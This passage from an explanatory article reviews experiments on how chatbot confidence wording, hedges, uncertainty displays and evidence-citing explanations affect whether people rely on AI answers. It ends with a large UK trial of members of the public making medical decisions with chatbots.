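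The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why chatbots write so confidently. Developers train them on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model that has already given an answer may also tend to continue with text that supports it. Their experiments didn't test either idea.

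The researchers tested matching the wording of answers to the model's confidence. Low-confidence answers would begin with "I am not sure", middling ones with "I am somewhat sure" and high-confidence ones with "I am sure". They simulated this by keeping only the ratings people had given when the wording happened to match. In those ratings, people's estimates were better calibrated, and people could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones.

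Even so, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. When people rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Like the people guessing incomes, they could now see when the model's confidence was low but had no better answer of their own.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedges strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 4% of those that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

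*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges on questions that people could look up. The 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right about four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group and impersonally for the other.

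| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but...") | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reliably lowered agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal hedges seemed to have a weaker effect, which could be due to chance.

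The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so people couldn't use them to identify wrong answers. In the first-person group, people were right about as often when the answer had no hedge (73.6%) as when it had one (75.7%). The most likely explanation for the improvement is that seeing some hedges made people warier of the whole system. They also searched the internet more often when an answer was hedged.

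The last row of the table shows that people without the AI did at least as well and took less time, because an AI that is wrong half the time isn't much help. General wariness is useful with such a system but could lead people to reject good advice from a more accurate one.

The puzzle game gave a less encouraging result. Poelitz and colleagues had 210 people read a player's instructions and the AI's messages, then judge whether the AI had picked the right piece. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong choices and couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to the messages about wrong choices, people accepted only 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

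A real AI can't hedge this precisely, because that would require identifying which of its choices were wrong. Poelitz and colleagues therefore also tested hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which predicted its errors barely better than chance. People deferred to these hedges but made no better decisions, and the researchers warn that such hedges can do more harm than good.

The two experiments' results may differ because only Kim's participants could look up the answer. Even a random hedge could prompt them to do a useful search. The people judging the puzzle moves couldn't see the board, so they had to accept the hedge without checking it.

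### Marking doubtful steps and words

A chatbot could also show which parts of a reply are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, four of which the chatbot got wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a single figure for the whole reply, a figure for each step of the reasoning, or red shading behind doubtful words.

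None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group, but they did change how people behaved. People who saw shaded words agreed with the chatbot more often than those who saw no uncertainty (73% against 67%). People who saw figures for each step were less sure of their own answers, but they opened the chatbot's links for only an estimated 32% of questions, compared with 56% among those who saw no uncertainty. They also searched the web less often.

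Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the figures for each step were clear enough for people to judge the reply without looking elsewhere. If so, people were relying on the model's output to judge where it might be wrong. The step figures came from the model's statements and the shading came from token probabilities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of finer detail from that of a different source.

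### Evidence in the explanation

People seem to benefit more from an explanation that points to evidence they can examine. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) watched 23 experienced trivia players compete alongside AI teammates. On some questions, a team guessed first, then saw two AIs' answers, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, before giving a final answer.

For one question, a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Nitrogen is correct, because it is element 7, and boron and fluorine are elements 5 and 9. A player who followed the higher percentage would have been wrong, but one who read the explanations could check the arithmetic. The team had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer.

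The confidence figures were generally poor guides in such disagreements. Teams were right 52.3% of the time when they based a decision on them. Different developers had built the AIs, so an answer given with 93% confidence by one was not necessarily more reliable than an answer given with 87% by another. By contrast, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

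This was a tournament, not a controlled comparison, so the AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways. The players were experts who could judge whether a clue supported an answer. Lay people who read the reasons for a skin diagnosis could often confirm that a sign was present without knowing whether it mattered.

Even the experts tended to choose explanations with surface features such as quotations or words repeated from the question. The best predictors of a right answer were sound reasoning and a grasp of the question. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both trust and correctness. A developer who just added more quotations might therefore gain trust without making the answers better.

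The teams' first guesses were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. The teams became better at choosing between the AIs as the tournament went on, probably because they kept learning which answers were right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache rarely gets such regular feedback.

### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that is the largest test of how members of the public make medical decisions with a chatbot. The 1,298 UK participants each received up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

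Three groups talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
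| Participant named one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies that a little under half of its answers included one. All the groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

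The first three rows of the table show two separate losses. The first occurred because people often didn't give the models all the necessary information. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of it, and in seven of these the person mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors know what to ask when a patient leaves out something important, but these models often failed to draw it out.

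The second loss occurred between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. They therefore chose from the suggestions only slightly better than chance, and often left out the relevant one.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. When asked to justify their choice, one participant wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

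The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people. It favoured longer lists, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and wrong conditions weren't penalised. But this can't explain why the control group did better than people with a chatbot, or why people failed to choose the right action.

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. Newer chatbots may ask better questions and give more consistent advice. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people will make better decisions with them. In their trial, chatbots' scores on exam-style questions predicted poorly how well people did when using them. Tests with simulated patients weren't much better at predicting this, because the simulated patients did better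 than real people and their results varied less.

The chatbots in this trial had no confidence indicator, so we can't tell whether one would have helped. Even a well-calibrated indicator could have missed the first loss, because a model can only estimate how well its answer fits what the person typed. *Wrong with Confidence* describes a similar problem with questions that leave out essential context. When models answered such questions anyway, only 5.7% of their replies stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

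### An indicator that people could act on

A useful indicator has to apply to a particular claim and make clear what any percentage measures. Readers could take "85% confident" in any of the four ways found in the interviews, but "in tests, 85 of 100 answers like this gave the right dose" has only one meaning. A link to the dosing sentence in the medicine's leaflet would let readers check the dose without a percentage.

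As with the mole app, the chance of a dangerous condition matters more than the chance that the main answer is right. "Migraine, 95% confidence" sounds like a reason to stay at home, even if the other 5% is the chance of a bleed around the brain.

An indicator should also identify any missing fact that would change the advice, and include what to do in either case. For the headache, a chatbot could write: "This may be a migraine, but you haven't said how quickly it began. If it reached its worst within a few minutes, call an ambulance now, because it could be a bleed around the brain." As with the suggested message to farmers, the reader can then supply the missing fact.

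None of these experiments tested a message like this, and the message would fail if the model asked about the wrong symptom. A fair trial would count how many people called an ambulance when they needed one and how many called when they didn't.
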